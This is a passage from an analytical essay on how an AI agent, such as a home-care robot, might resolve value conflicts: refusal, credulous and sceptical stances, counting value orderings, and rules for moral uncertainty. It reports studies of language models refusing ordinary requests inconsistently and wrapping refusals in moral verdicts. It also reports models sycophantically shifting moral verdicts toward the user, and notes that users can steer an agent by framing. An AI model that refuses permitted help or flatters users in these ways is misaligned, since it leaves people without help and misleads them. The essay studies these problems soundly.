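Refusal harms the person who needs something to change. If a tenant asks how to get round a housing rule that discriminates against families and the agent refuses, the tenant is still bound by the rule and the landlord has lost nothing. Helping more often isn't enough to fix this. Grok 4 helped people get round defective rules more often than any other model, in 58.0% of cases, but it also helped people evade fair rules in 33.5% of cases. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases of obvious injustice, so their figures don't show how often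 models refuse when reasonable people disagree about the rule.

A refusal can also contain a moral verdict. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), most models justified most of their refusals in ethical terms, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 92% of its refusals. If the robot tells the daughter that it would be wrong to discuss her mother's health, it has told her that K1 wins.

Whether a model refuses seems to have little to do with how hard the question is. In the study of 20 dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 trials on two veterinary questions under some settings, but none when it had a fixed reasoning budget. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), a small model, Gemma 2 9B, abstained on 99.2% of one set of direct questions, but on 3.4% when the researchers hid the cue in an easy puzzle. Two people who ask the same question in different words may therefore not both get an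 answer.

Whether an agent refuses to decide may also depend on how hard people press it. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes responded to dilemmas by saying that an AI has no moral preferences, so the researchers told them to pick an option. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), one of the eight declined to choose in the trolley problem, but when pressed, all eight judged that Heinz was justified in stealing a drug to save his wife. If refusals give way this easily, they mostly burden people who don't press for an answer.

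Outright indecision is rarer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney expressed indecision in very few cases, far less often than people did. So a model that advises against acting is usually giving a verdict, not expressing indecision.

### Applying the four tests to inaction

An agent that always leaves things as they are would say no to both versions of every dilemma in Lee and colleagues' set, and so fail the default test on every one. For example, whether the robot's inaction keeps the mother's secret depends on the factory setting of the nightly log.

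A default might not be arbitrary if it matches what would happen without the robot. The daughter would then know only what her mother chose to tell her, and perhaps the robot shouldn't change that. This is a better baseline than a factory setting, but the designer has to say which earlier situation counts and why. If the robot replaced a neighbour who would have mentioned the fall, the same reasoning favours telling the daughter. The choice of baseline will probably depend on how much weight the designer gives to the mother's control over her own affairs.

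How finely the values are divided affects whether there is an impasse, but it doesn't otherwise affect inaction. How people describe the options does matter. The robot's silence can fairly be described as "keeping a confidence" or "concealing an accident", and a designer who calls it "no action" has chosen a third description.

The rule seems to pass the change-of-person test, because the robot stays silent whoever it serves. But if the mother wanted her daughter to know and the daughter had asked not to hear about minor falls, staying silent would override the mother's wishes instead. Whoever wants the current situation to continue gets her way without having to give a reason.

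If the maker publishes the rule "When values conflict, the robot takes no action", a family won't learn much from it unless they also know every setting that counts as no action. "The robot does not report a fall without injury unless the resident agrees" is much clearer. This rule puts the resident's privacy and autonomy above safety for minor falls.

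## Choosing any option that some ordering accepts

A bolder designer could turn the sceptical stance round. Instead of waiting for every ordering to agree, the robot would need only one:

> The agent may take an action if at least one of the value orderings considered accepts it.

Here, an ordering accepts an action if someone who held that ordering would act on an argument for it. This credulous stance permits any action that at least one ordering accepts, even when two such actions exclude each other. The robot may tell the daughter about the fall, because two orderings accept that, and it may keep quiet, because four do. It may not announce the fall to the whole street, because none of the three values supplies an argument for doing so.

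An agent that follows the rule can always cite a reasonable ordering under which it did the right thing, but in an impasse it could also have cited one if it had done the opposite.

### Sceptical about facts, credulous about actions

The best defence of the stance is Henry Prakken's 2006 paper *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, which argues that in some contexts people should be sceptical about facts and credulous about actions. In his example, a lecturer named John wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk that day in a remote town. He can get there by car or by bus, but he can't work in either. He has no reason to prefer the paper or the talk, so he should just pick one. Then his friend Bob mentions a train, on which he could work. Another friend, Mary, warns of a rail strike on Friday, but Bob doesn't believe her. John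 trusts them equally, so he isn't free to believe Bob over Mary just because a train would suit him, even though he was free to choose the talk over the paper.

Prakken's reason is that only the dispute about the strike has a true answer. John can phone the railway company. When the conflict is about what to do, there is nothing comparable to find out, and "an arbitrary choice between credulously acceptable alternatives is perfectly rational". His procedure works like this:

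1. Sort the arguments into factual and practical ones. A practical argument can never defeat a factual one, so wanting a train is no evidence that it will run.
2. Find the arguments that the most cautious method, grounded semantics, accepts.
3. Discard every argument that a factual argument defeats, unless something accepted in step 2 defeats that factual argument in turn.
4. Find the preferred extensions of what remains. The agent may act on any argument that belongs to at least one of them.

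Mary's claim and Bob's defeat each other, so step 2 accepts neither. Step 3 discards the train because no accepted argument defeats the warning about the strike. The paper and the talk remain, and John chooses between them. Prakken adds that an agent can't settle all the facts before thinking about what to do. For example, whether the trains are running matters to John only because he is considering the talk.

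An awkward consequence of Step 3 is that the mother can get her way without proving anything, just by raising a factual doubt that the robot can't resolve in time. Suppose she says that her doctor has already dealt with the risk, while the robot has some evidence from its call log that he hasn't heard about the fall. The robot can't tell which is right. Her claim defeats T, and nothing accepted defeats her claim, so the procedure discards T and permits only silence.

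Bench-Capon put to Prakken the related objection that an agent can't rationally do anything if all its options rest on disputed facts. Prakken considers two ways out. The agent could calculate expected utilities, which requires figures that people seldom have. Or it could show the user all the arguments and let her decide, but Prakken thinks this blurs the difference between disputes about facts and disputes about action.

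### Levi's rule for unresolved conflict

The philosopher Isaac Levi had reached a similar rule twenty years earlier, in his book *Hard Choices*. He thought of values as commitments that limit how a person may rank her options but usually leave more than one ranking permissible. In an example from the chapter *Value Structures*, Jones owes Smith money. His commitment to repaying his debts requires him to rank paying by cash or by cheque above not paying, but it doesn't determine how he should rank cash against a cheque. Levi calls an option V-admissible if it is best on at least one permissible ranking, and in another chapter, *Choice and Foreknowledge* (1986), he says a rational agent should choose only among such options.

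Levi and Prakken both leave the agent with several permitted options, and neither claims that those options are equally good. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, adds that choosing one of them doesn't commit the agent to judging it best. On this view the robot could tell the daughter without claiming that safety outranks privacy.

Levi and Prakken disagree about how to act when the facts are uncertain. Levi lets an agent who can't settle the odds keep several probability assignments and choose any option that is best under at least one of them. If John can't rule out either friend's account, Levi lets him take the train, because it is best if Bob is right, but Prakken forbids it.

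Levi's rule can also forbid a compromise. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, imagines George, who wants to stay the course in a war, and Tony, who wants to leave at once. Both rank a phased withdrawal second. If each man's best option scores 1 and his worst scores 0, and the phased withdrawal scores below one half for both, then no weighted blend of their views ranks it first, so the rule prohibits it. George and Tony differ only about probabilities, but Levi wants the rule to include blends of conflicting values too.

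The robot might have a compromise of this kind, such as hinting to the daughter that her mother would like a visit. Suppose the hint scores 0.3 for someone who puts safety first and 0.4 for someone who puts privacy first. An even blend of the two gives it 0.35, against 0.5 for telling and 0.5 for silence. If the hint scored 0.6 with both, the even blend would put it first and the robot could use it. A compromise can come first under some blend only if its two scores add up to at least 1, so one that scored 0.6 and 0.1 never would. Levi's test of scoring below half with both is therefore not quite right. A plain value ordering can't distinguish between these compromises because it has no such scores.

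Finally, Prakken leaves John to choose arbitrarily, while Levi allows a second criterion. One example is security, which in his version means choosing the admissible option whose lowest expected value is highest. Levi doesn't require security, and he says that any second criterion expresses a further part of the decision-maker's own goals and values. That works for John, because the paper and the promise are his own. The robot, however, has to ask whose values its second criterion would express. To compare its worst outcomes, a broken hip and a breach of confidence, it would also need the ranking of safety against privacy that it lacks.

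### Three ways to pick

So in an impasse the stance permits telling and permits silence, and something else has to choose. (An agent could also measure how much of the permissible set favours each option, as Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, do for probabilities, but that is a rule of its own.)

When John picks the paper, he chooses freely and lives with his choice. It's hard to say what the equivalent would be in a robot. If its maker leaves the choice to a language model, the outcome will depend on the model's training and on how somebody happened to word the question. Calling this free choice means only that nobody knows what settled the matter, not that the choice was neutral.

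Choosing by lottery is more honest. It doesn't require ranking the options, and a coin toss gives each woman the same chance of having her way. But the designer must set the odds, and one ticket per option gives telling a one-half chance, while one ticket per ordering gives it one-third. A toss is also a slightly odd recommendation for this stance, because no ordering accepts it. Someone who puts safety first would rather the robot told, and someone who puts privacy first would rather it kept quiet. A defender can answer that the toss is only a way of picking between two permitted options, not a third option. That seems right to the extent that the stakes on each side are comparable. Where they aren't, as with the pedestrian and the scratched car, tossing a coin would be monstrous, and only a careful choice of which orderings to admit prevents it.

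Deciding by a fair coin also stops being fair if the robot tosses the coin after every fall. Over three falls, the daughter has a one in eight chance of hearing about none of them and a one in eight chance of hearing about all of them. The mother, who wants her to know nothing, and the daughter, who wants to know everything, therefore each have a seven in eight chance of not getting what they want.

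Tossing once and keeping the result avoids this, and leads to the third method, staying with whatever ordering the robot used first. This resembles the legal doctrine of *stare decisis*, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe. Under it, a decision should be consistent with past decisions, although judges can distinguish an earlier case by pointing to some feature of the new one. But a court gives reasons for its first decision, and a robot that began with a coin toss has none, so the result of that toss would determine how it responds to every later fall.

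The robot also has to record which ordering it used, not just what it did. Suppose it kept quiet after the first fall, which four orderings accept. Before the second fall, a new medicine leaves the mother unable to decide for herself, which defeats K2. Three of the four orderings still recommend silence, but the one that ranks autonomy first, safety second and privacy last now recommends telling. If the robot recorded only that it kept quiet, its record doesn't settle which recommendation to follow.

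### Two identical falls

In one version, the robot chooses afresh each time. On Monday the mother falls, is unhurt and asks the robot to tell no one. When the daughter asks how her mother has been, the robot tells her about the fall. On Thursday exactly the same thing happens, but the robot keeps quiet. Both acts are permitted. The two orderings that put safety first accept telling the daughter, and the other four accept keeping quiet, so no single ordering accepts both.

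John could finish his paper one Friday and give a talk the next without anybody calling him irrational. Levi would defend him, since Levi's rule openly gives up some of the usual requirements of consistency between choices. Levi's exchange with the statistician Peter Walley about betting gives a better reason to doubt the rule. One bet pays $55 if some event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and a second pays $55 if the event doesn't happen and loses $45 if it does. Someone who has no idea of the odds and is offered the bets one at a time may cautiously refuse both and get nothing, although together they pay $10 for certain. Levi replies that a person who expects both offers should consider them together, and one who doesn't expect the second has nothing to worry about.

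The robot's maker expects more than one fall. Over Monday and Thursday together, the robot can tell both times, stay silent both times, or tell only once, on either day. If each fall matters separately and equally, the two orderings that put safety first prefer telling twice, and the other four prefer silence twice. All six rank telling once in the middle. The stance therefore permits telling on one day and silence on the other when each choice is judged alone, but by its own standard it forbids the combination, because no ordering ranks it first.

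There are two ways to avoid this conclusion. Levi allows blends of rankings, and a blend that ranked telling and silence exactly equal would accept any mixture of the two. More plausibly, someone might value taking turns and think it fair that the daughter gets her way on Monday and the mother on Thursday. That is a good reason for the pattern, but it has to be the robot's actual reason. A robot that tossed a coin each time and happened to alternate would not be acting on it.

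Whether or not the inconsistency is irrational, it harms both women. After Monday the mother has reason to think that the robot reports falls, and she may hide the next one. The daughter is worse off on Thursday than if the robot had never told her anything, because she now takes its silence to mean that nothing happened. The two cases therefore differ, because Monday's report changed what both women expect of the robot.

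The complaint changes when the robot treats two families differently. Two mothers have the same fall, and the robot keeps only one mother's secret. If both acts were permitted, neither mother was wronged by the act itself, and the one whose secret came out can't claim that the robot had to keep it. She can still ask why it told on her and not on the other mother. It's no answer that some reasonable people would have told, because the same people would have told on the other mother too. She is owed a reason, as a party to a lawsuit would be. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say of law that "we do not want the choice to be arbitrary".

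### Whoever frames the request

A rule that allows any option accepted by at least one value ordering is easy to exploit, because the person asking can supply an ordering that permits what they already want. If the daughter says that nothing matters more than her mother's safety, the robot concludes that it may tell her. If the mother says that a person's health is her own business, it concludes that it may stay silent.

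Formal models of debate allow the same move. Modgil and Bench-Capon's *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* discusses some dialogue games in which a player whose argument is attacked can save it by claiming that its value outranks the attacker's. The opponent can claim the reverse, and the game tracks each player's commitments. Under the paper's revised rules, a player can defend an argument without committing to any ranking if every ordering accepts it. So it is a warning sign if the daughter's case works only once the robot has agreed that safety comes first. The robot's conversation with her also has no opponent, because her mother is in another room.

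Language models do seem prone to this. Besides the effect of wording that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025, several experiments from 2026 measured the effect of the user. *SWAY* (2026) scored six models on how much more they agreed with a stance when a prompt nudged them towards it than when it nudged them away, with zero meaning no effect. On disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral. The effect was larger when the models judged which of two answers was better, with Mistral averaging 1.35.

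*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent verdicts on such posts with the verdicts they gave when replying to the person who wrote the post. In all seven, the most common change was from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong". Two of the models made the opposite change in only 4.0% and 3.5% of the posts where they had originally judged the writer not in the wrong. Some models moved to taking neither side instead of agreeing. On unpopular opinions, GPT-5 did this in 17.6% of the cases where it had originally disagreed.

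How people reach a model matters too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measured moral sycophancy, broadly the tendency to side with the user on a moral question:

| Model | Rate in one access mode | Rate in another |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.3% |

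The direction also differs between models, so a maker who tested the robot's model in one setting would know little about how it behaves in another.

Other results cast doubt on the idea that models simply tell users what they want to hear. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented positions on moral dilemmas as the model's own, the user's or another AI's, and none of the eight models tested committed more often to the user's position than to its own. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) used the same kinds of influence, including emotional appeals and appeals to virtue, to push models in both directions, and found that some pushes backfired. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studied eleven models and found that those most easily moved by an opposing opinion weren't reliably the ones most easily moved by a bare challenge.

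The result that matters most for an impasse comes from that last study, where pushback had several times more effect on questions near a model's boundary between one answer and the other. A case on which reasonable orderings disagree is likely to lie near such a boundary. But firm answers are not safe either, because in the most affected models about half of the total effect came from questions they had answered with certainty.

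These experiments show that the person asking can change a model's verdict, though none of them asked a model to follow the credulous stance. Such a change is a fault in an agent that is supposed to have a single answer, but it is hard to call it one under the credulous stance, which permits both verdicts.

### Relabelling, defaults and the list of orderings

Judged only by what it permits, the stance does well on the tests for a hidden value choice. If the designer merges privacy and autonomy into "respect", the robot may still tell and may still keep quiet. If she merges safety and autonomy into "the mother's welfare", no ordering clearly recommends telling any longer, but telling remains permitted as long as one preferred extension is enough. Levi's version is more vulnerable to such choices. In *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, he answers an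 objection from Stephen Leeds that the criterion depends on how one divides up the possible consequences.

Switching the nightly log on or off doesn't change which options are permitted either, and neither does changing whom the robot serves. The problem arises in the second step, when the robot chooses among those options. A language model left to choose freely may lean towards whatever counts as inaction and towards whoever is talking to it, so it is likely to fail both the default test and the change-of-person test. Flipping a coin passes both tests. Sticking with the first ordering passes the default test only if the first choice did, and it favours whichever woman got her way when that choice was made.

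Disclosure is harder, because the ranking can enter through the list of orderings that the robot considers. Adding an ordering to the list can only add options, whereas under the sceptical stance it can only remove them, and a single ordering is enough to allow an option. If the maker quietly adds an ordering that puts honest dealing with insurers first, the robot may report the fall to the mother's insurance company, even if every other ordering on the list rejects that.

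## Choosing the option accepted under the most orderings

Under the credulous stance, one ordering is enough to permit an option, however many others reject it. A designer who dislikes this might let the orderings vote:

> For each option, count the value orderings that accept it, and choose the option with the highest count.

In the robot's case, four orderings accept silence and two accept telling, so the robot keeps quiet. The rule has several advantages. It usually picks an option, it gives the same answer after two identical falls, and the robot can apply it without asking anyone. Unlike a coin toss, it also supplies a reason, because the robot can tell the daughter that most rankings of the three values favour silence. But this two-thirds majority is a share of the possible rankings, not of people's votes, and whoever wrote the list of values determined how many rankings there are.

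### What the count measures

For disputes like the robot's, we can prove what the count measures. Suppose that:

1. each argument has a value of its own,
2. arguments for rival options all attack one another, and
3. arguments for the same option never do.

Under every ordering, the argument whose value ranks highest is accepted, and it defeats every argument for a rival option. The other arguments for its own option are then accepted too, because it has defeated all their attackers. So the accepted option is always the one supported by the highest-ranked value, whatever the order of the remaining values.

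The rest is arithmetic. With n values, each value comes top in (n – 1)! of the n! orderings. An option with k values on its side therefore wins this share of them:

k × (n – 1)! / n! = k / n

The share of orderings under which an option is accepted equals its share of the value labels. Silence is accepted under two thirds of the orderings because the designer wrote two labels for what is good about silence and one for what is good about telling.

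Other designers could have divided the values differently. They might have treated privacy and autonomy as a single value, respect. A second fall might kill the mother, damage her health or leave her in pain, and someone could reasonably treat life, health and freedom from pain as three values, each with its own argument for telling.

| Values behind telling | Values behind silence | Orderings that accept telling | The robot should |
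|---|---|---|---|
| safety | privacy, autonomy | 2 of 6 | keep quiet |
| safety | respect | 1 of 2 | (tie) |
| survival, health | privacy, autonomy | 12 of 24 | (tie) |
| survival, health | respect | 4 of 6 | tell |
| survival, health, freedom from pain | privacy, autonomy | 72 of 120 | tell |

The fall, the request and the daughter's question are the same in every row.

Adding a value that no argument uses doesn't change the share of orderings under which each option is accepted. If the designer adds thrift to the original list, telling is accepted under 8 of 24 orderings, still a third. To change the share, someone has to attach a new value to an argument that bears on the choice, and the daughter and her mother can both do that.

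In a dispute with only two values, the rule can't break an impasse. There are two orderings, and if they favour different options, each option is accepted under one. This happens to Hal when Carla is a pharmacist, and to the car in the tunnel.

The proof doesn't cover rival arguments that share a value. If K3, the argument about hidden falls, is added to the robot's dispute, the two orderings that put safety first don't settle the conflict between T and K3, and silence wins by four orderings to none. The count then depends on the attacks between arguments as well as the labels, but the same designer chose both.

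### Is every ordering equally likely?

A defender could say that the robot should treat all orderings alike because it has no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference and showed its flaw. If we know nothing about the populations of countries, the principle makes a man as likely to come from Great Britain as from France, and as likely to come from Ireland as from France. It also makes him as likely to come from the British Isles as from France, which contradicts the first two judgements taken together. The robot's designer makes the same mistake with survival, health and safety. Even if it is meant to admit ignorance, giving every ordering an equal chance is a definite claim about how likely safety is to come first, and that claim changes when the same values are labelled differently.

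Removing the orderings that nobody would defend doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones still need weights. The count is tied in the table's row with survival, health, privacy and autonomy. Most people would agree that survival matters more than privacy, so suppose the designer keeps only the 12 orderings that rank it higher. Survival comes top in six of them, health in three and autonomy in three, so telling now wins by nine to three. Hardly anyone would contest this restriction, yet it breaks the tie by a wide margin in a case where the mother is unhurt and her survival is probably not much in question.

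These figures count value orderings, and the share of people who favour an option can be very different. Suppose the maker asks 100 residents which value matters most after a minor fall, and 70 say safety, 20 privacy and 10 autonomy. Telling then has the support of 70% of the people but is accepted under only 33% of the orderings. The share of people is also much harder to change by relabelling. If the survey offers survival and health instead of safety, the 70 will split between those two values, but nearly all of them will still favour telling.

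So a count of people is a better rule than a count of orderings, provided that the robot counts the right thing. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, describe a panel of three experts who must decide whether to ban diesel cars. One objection is that artisans can't afford new cars (social fairness). A reply is that the city could subsidise them (also social fairness), and the answer to that is that the city can't afford any more costs (economic viability). The ban itself serves the environment. The experts rank the values like this:

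- Expert 1: viability, infrastructure, fairness, environment.
- Expert 2: viability, environment, fairness, infrastructure.
- Expert 3: fairness, environment, viability, infrastructure.

One way to combine the experts' orderings is to give a value three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Viability gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2. Under this collective ordering, the lack of money defeats the subsidy, so the artisans' objection stands and defeats the ban. But two of the three experts accept the ban under their own orderings. Expert 2 ranks the environment above fairness, so the artisans' objection fails. Expert 3 ranks fairness above everything, so the subsidy survives and answers the objection.

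Lisowski and colleagues also apply Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to value orderings. Suppose there are three or more values, and a method of combining people's orderings respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two values using only people's rankings of those two. Then one person's ordering always prevails. The robot can avoid much of this problem by counting how many people's orderings recommend each option. With two options, a majority of recommendations is at least well defined.

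Following the majority can still be unfair when the same choice keeps coming up. If four orderings, or 60% of families, favour silence, the agent stays silent every time, and after thirty falls the daughter has heard nothing. A lottery with one ticket per ordering has its own faults, but it would sometimes follow the minority view, giving her about ten reports.

### Counting weightings instead of orderings

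Operational researchers have a method that counts over numerical weights instead of orderings, called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. They developed it in the 1990s for decisions in which people could not agree, or would not say, how to weigh the criteria. It works like this:

1. Score each option on each criterion.
2. Take every possible set of weights that adds up to 1.
3. For each set, multiply the scores by the weights, add them up and see which option comes first.
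4. Report the share of weightings that put each option first, which is called its acceptability index.

In practice a computer estimates the share by drawing thousands of weightings at random.

Suppose telling scores 1 on safety and 0 on the rest, and silence scores 0 on safety and 1 on both privacy and autonomy. Telling comes first only when safety has more than half the weight, which happens in a quarter of the weightings. Telling came first in a third of the orderings, and each ordering covers an equal share of the weightings, so its share is smaller here only because weights add up. Someone who gives safety 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each puts safety first, but this method favours silence for her because privacy and autonomy together outweigh safety. Value-based argumentation never combines two weaker reasons in this way, and it is debatable whether it should.

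The method has the same problem with how values are labelled. Merging privacy and autonomy into one value raises the share of orderings under which telling is accepted from a quarter to a half, and so does splitting safety into two values. Splitting safety into three raises the share to 11 in 16.

The method does have two features that a designer should want. First, the scores can reflect what is at stake. If a second fall would be serious enough to triple telling's advantage on safety, telling needs only a quarter of the weight on safety, and the share of weightings that favour it rises from 25% to about 56%. Second, the method shows what priorities would lead someone to favour each option. With the original scores, the weightings that favour telling give safety two thirds of the weight on average and each of the other values one sixth. Those that favour silence give safety about 22% and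 each of the others 39%. A maker could show a family these two profiles and ask which is closer to their own view. Analysts often use the method this way, to inform the people deciding, and that seems much better than letting the larger share win.

### Rules for moral uncertainty

Counting looks better founded under moral uncertainty, where one ordering is correct but unknown. There is now a large philosophical literature on this problem. A person's credence in a moral theory is how confident she is that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers have proposed several ways to act on credences:

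| Rule | What to choose |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | whatever the theory with the highest credence recommends |
| My Favourite Option | the option most likely to be right |
| Maximising expected moral value | the option with the highest average value, weighting each theory's valuation by its credence |
| Borda rule | the option with the best average position in the theories' rankings, weighted in the same way |

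Choosing the option accepted under the most orderings is the same as applying My Favourite Option with equal credence in every ordering. The rule is therefore related to others that are taken seriously, and the arguments about those rules show which of its faults come from assuming equal credences.

My Favourite Theory is the view most obviously affected by how moral theories are divided up. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives 30% credence to each. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids killing, although her total credence in utilitarianism is still 60%.

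Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman answered this by counting two theories as the same if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Tracy, who is almost certain that benefits to the worse off matter more but doesn't know how much more. She spreads 98% of her credence over 98 versions of that view, which differ in some very rare cases. She gives the other 2% to utilitarianism, which is therefore her favourite theory, so under the rule she should follow it even when all the others disagree with it.

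Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks that this objection fails. It may assume that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that is My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. Otherwise, it assumes that the 98 versions belong together. In that case there is a correct way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. But this reply doesn't help someone who has to say how many values "safety" contains, because they can know that a correct grouping exists without knowing what it is.

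My Favourite Option handles Sophie's case easily, because 30% and 30% add up to 60%. Adding weights this way also fixes the problem with counting orderings. If an agent gave safety a weight of one third and then split it into survival and health, the two would share that third, and telling would still have one third. Counting orderings would instead give each part a full share. Any designer who insists on adding up orderings should use weights, but they only keep the original number fixed. They don't explain why safety started with a third and not the half it would have had if "respect" were the only other value. The designer can defend the number if it came from a survey, but it is arbitrary if it came from the first draft of a list of values.

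### Stakes

Weights of this kind also leave out how much is at stake. Four of the six orderings favour silence whether the second fall would bruise the mother's knee or kill her. If the robot gives each ordering a credence of one sixth, and wrongly telling does 1 unit of harm while wrongly keeping quiet does d units, the expected harm is 4/6 for telling and 2d/6 for silence. Telling is then better whenever d is more than 2, so the robot needs an estimate of d as well as its credences.

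MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the stakes looks reckless. Susan must choose between medicines and is evenly divided on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is permissible if it doesn't and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. She could not choose B under either My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option, because it is never the best option, whether or not chimpanzee welfare matters, but B is plainly the sensible choice. MacAskill and colleagues think people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise expected moral value wherever they can calculate it.

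Often the gaps between options can't be compared across theories. A theory might rank murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help, without any fact about the size of the gaps. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant this way. Even when two theories both have gaps of definite size, they may have no common unit. Gustafsson's example is a utilitarian who cares about total well-being and another who cares about the average. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, the average view will hardly ever affect a decision, and any other exchange rate seems arbitrary. A value ordering contains even less information than Kant's ranking. It ranks only values, so the robot can't calculate d from it.

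For theories that only rank, *Ordinal Theories and the Social Choice Analogy*, a chapter of the same book, defends the Borda rule. An option's score under a theory is the number of options that the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the theory and adds up the results. Julia, a judge, is confident that a murder defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, acquit or order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely:

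| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontological | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

Under My Favourite Option, Julia should convict an innocent man, because she has the most credence, 35%, in that option being best. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which scores 0.68, compared with –0.08 for acquitting and –0.60 for convicting. Unlike a count of first places, the Borda rule takes account of Julia's certainty that the retrial is at least second best.

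With only two options, though, the Borda rule always agrees with the count, so it adds nothing. With more options, it has a labelling problem of its own. Suppose the robot could tell the daughter by phone or by text, and all six orderings rank the call above the text. The four that favour silence rank silence first, then the call, then the text. The two that favour telling rank the call first, then the text, then silence. Silence and the call now tie on points. If the designer adds a letter, which all six orderings rank below the text, the call wins. Silence loses because the designer listed extra ways of telling that every ordering ranks below the call. MacAskill's remedy is to weight the options so that near-duplicates share one weight, but someone has to choose these weights too.

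Gustafsson used to defend My Favourite Theory, and part of its appeal was that it avoided exchange rates. He now rejects it because of what happens when an agent expects to learn something. An agent is evenly divided between two theories and will soon hear an argument that raises its credence in one of them to 60%. Whichever theory the argument favours, the agent will then face a choice between two acts:

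- The bold act is worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other.
- The safe act is worth 4 on both.

My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule all recommend the bold act each time. But whichever theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so the bold plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 4 for the safe plan. The agent can therefore know in advance that the bold plan is worse. Each calculation uses only one theory's units, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary exchange rate between theories. This seems to be the strongest argument against ignoring stakes, and it applies to a robot whose maker updates its credences from time to time.

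Ignoring stakes does protect the agent from fanaticism, in which a theory it thinks is almost certainly false decides everything because the stakes would be enormous if the theory were true. This can happen when an agent maximises expected value. Suppose it has 1% credence in a view on which betraying a confidence is 1,000 units bad. That view adds 10 units to the expected badness of betrayal, so the agent would protect any secret if the other views had only a few units at stake. Exaggeration is a problem for any procedure that compares the strength of people's reasons, but a daughter who exaggerates how strongly she feels doesn't change a count of orderings.

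### Credences that change with the context

Even a careful survey may give the wrong weights for the case at hand. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that people state their moral preferences about simple, invented dilemmas, and that an agent should adjust the resulting credences to its situation. In their example, FROBO, a small firefighting robot, is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, but not both.

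The case for the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, and FROBO has neither the time nor the computing power to predict that well. The duty to rescue someone in immediate danger doesn't depend on it. So the credence in utilitarianism should fall, but only for the judgement about the left room. Szabo and Modgil calculate an adjusted credence for each theory t and each action x:

adjusted credence = α × g(x, t) × c(t)

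Here c(t) is the original credence in theory t, g(x, t) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the theory can judge action x in this context, and α makes the results add up to 1. FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and g is 0.1 for the utilitarian judgement of the left room and 1 otherwise. The credence in utilitarianism drops to about 0.13 for the left room and stays at 0.6 for the right room. A more cautious version takes the smaller of g and c instead of multiplying them, which gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.2 for the left room.

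With the cautious version and some assumed values, the right room has an expected value of 1.2 and the left room 0.2, so FROBO saves the patient. It would also do so with the original credences, which give 1.2 and 0.6, because the example assumes that deontology has three units at stake and utilitarianism one. The context widens the margin but doesn't change the decision.

Using different credences for different actions can lead an agent to choose one action even when every theory prefers the other. The paper proves this for a broad class of methods. In its second example, both theories prefer the left room, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3, but the adjusted credences give the left room 2.2 and the right room about 2.61, so FROBO goes right. Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.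 They use the example of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had the higher admission rate in each department but men had the higher rate overall, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison seems to count against them. In the Berkeley case, people usually conclude that the departments' figures are right to trust and that the combined figure misleads. By analogy, FROBO should trust the two theories, which agree, over a total that mixes them in different proportions for each room. The home-care robot could choose an action that every value ordering rejects, in a case where there was no impasse to begin with. A designer who wants credences to depend on context can avoid this by using the same adjusted credences for every option.

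The argument for telling depends on the robot's forecast of a second fall. Giving its forecasts only half weight lowers telling's share from one third to one fifth. This adjustment is sensible if the half comes from the robot's record of predicting falls. If the designer just picked it, he has ranked safety lower while presenting the change as a technical correction. The argument against telling also involves a forecast, since the mother's loss of privacy may or may not lead to anything she would mind. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to use either of their formulas, and they leave open whether context makes fanaticism better or worse.

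### Relabelling and the other three tests

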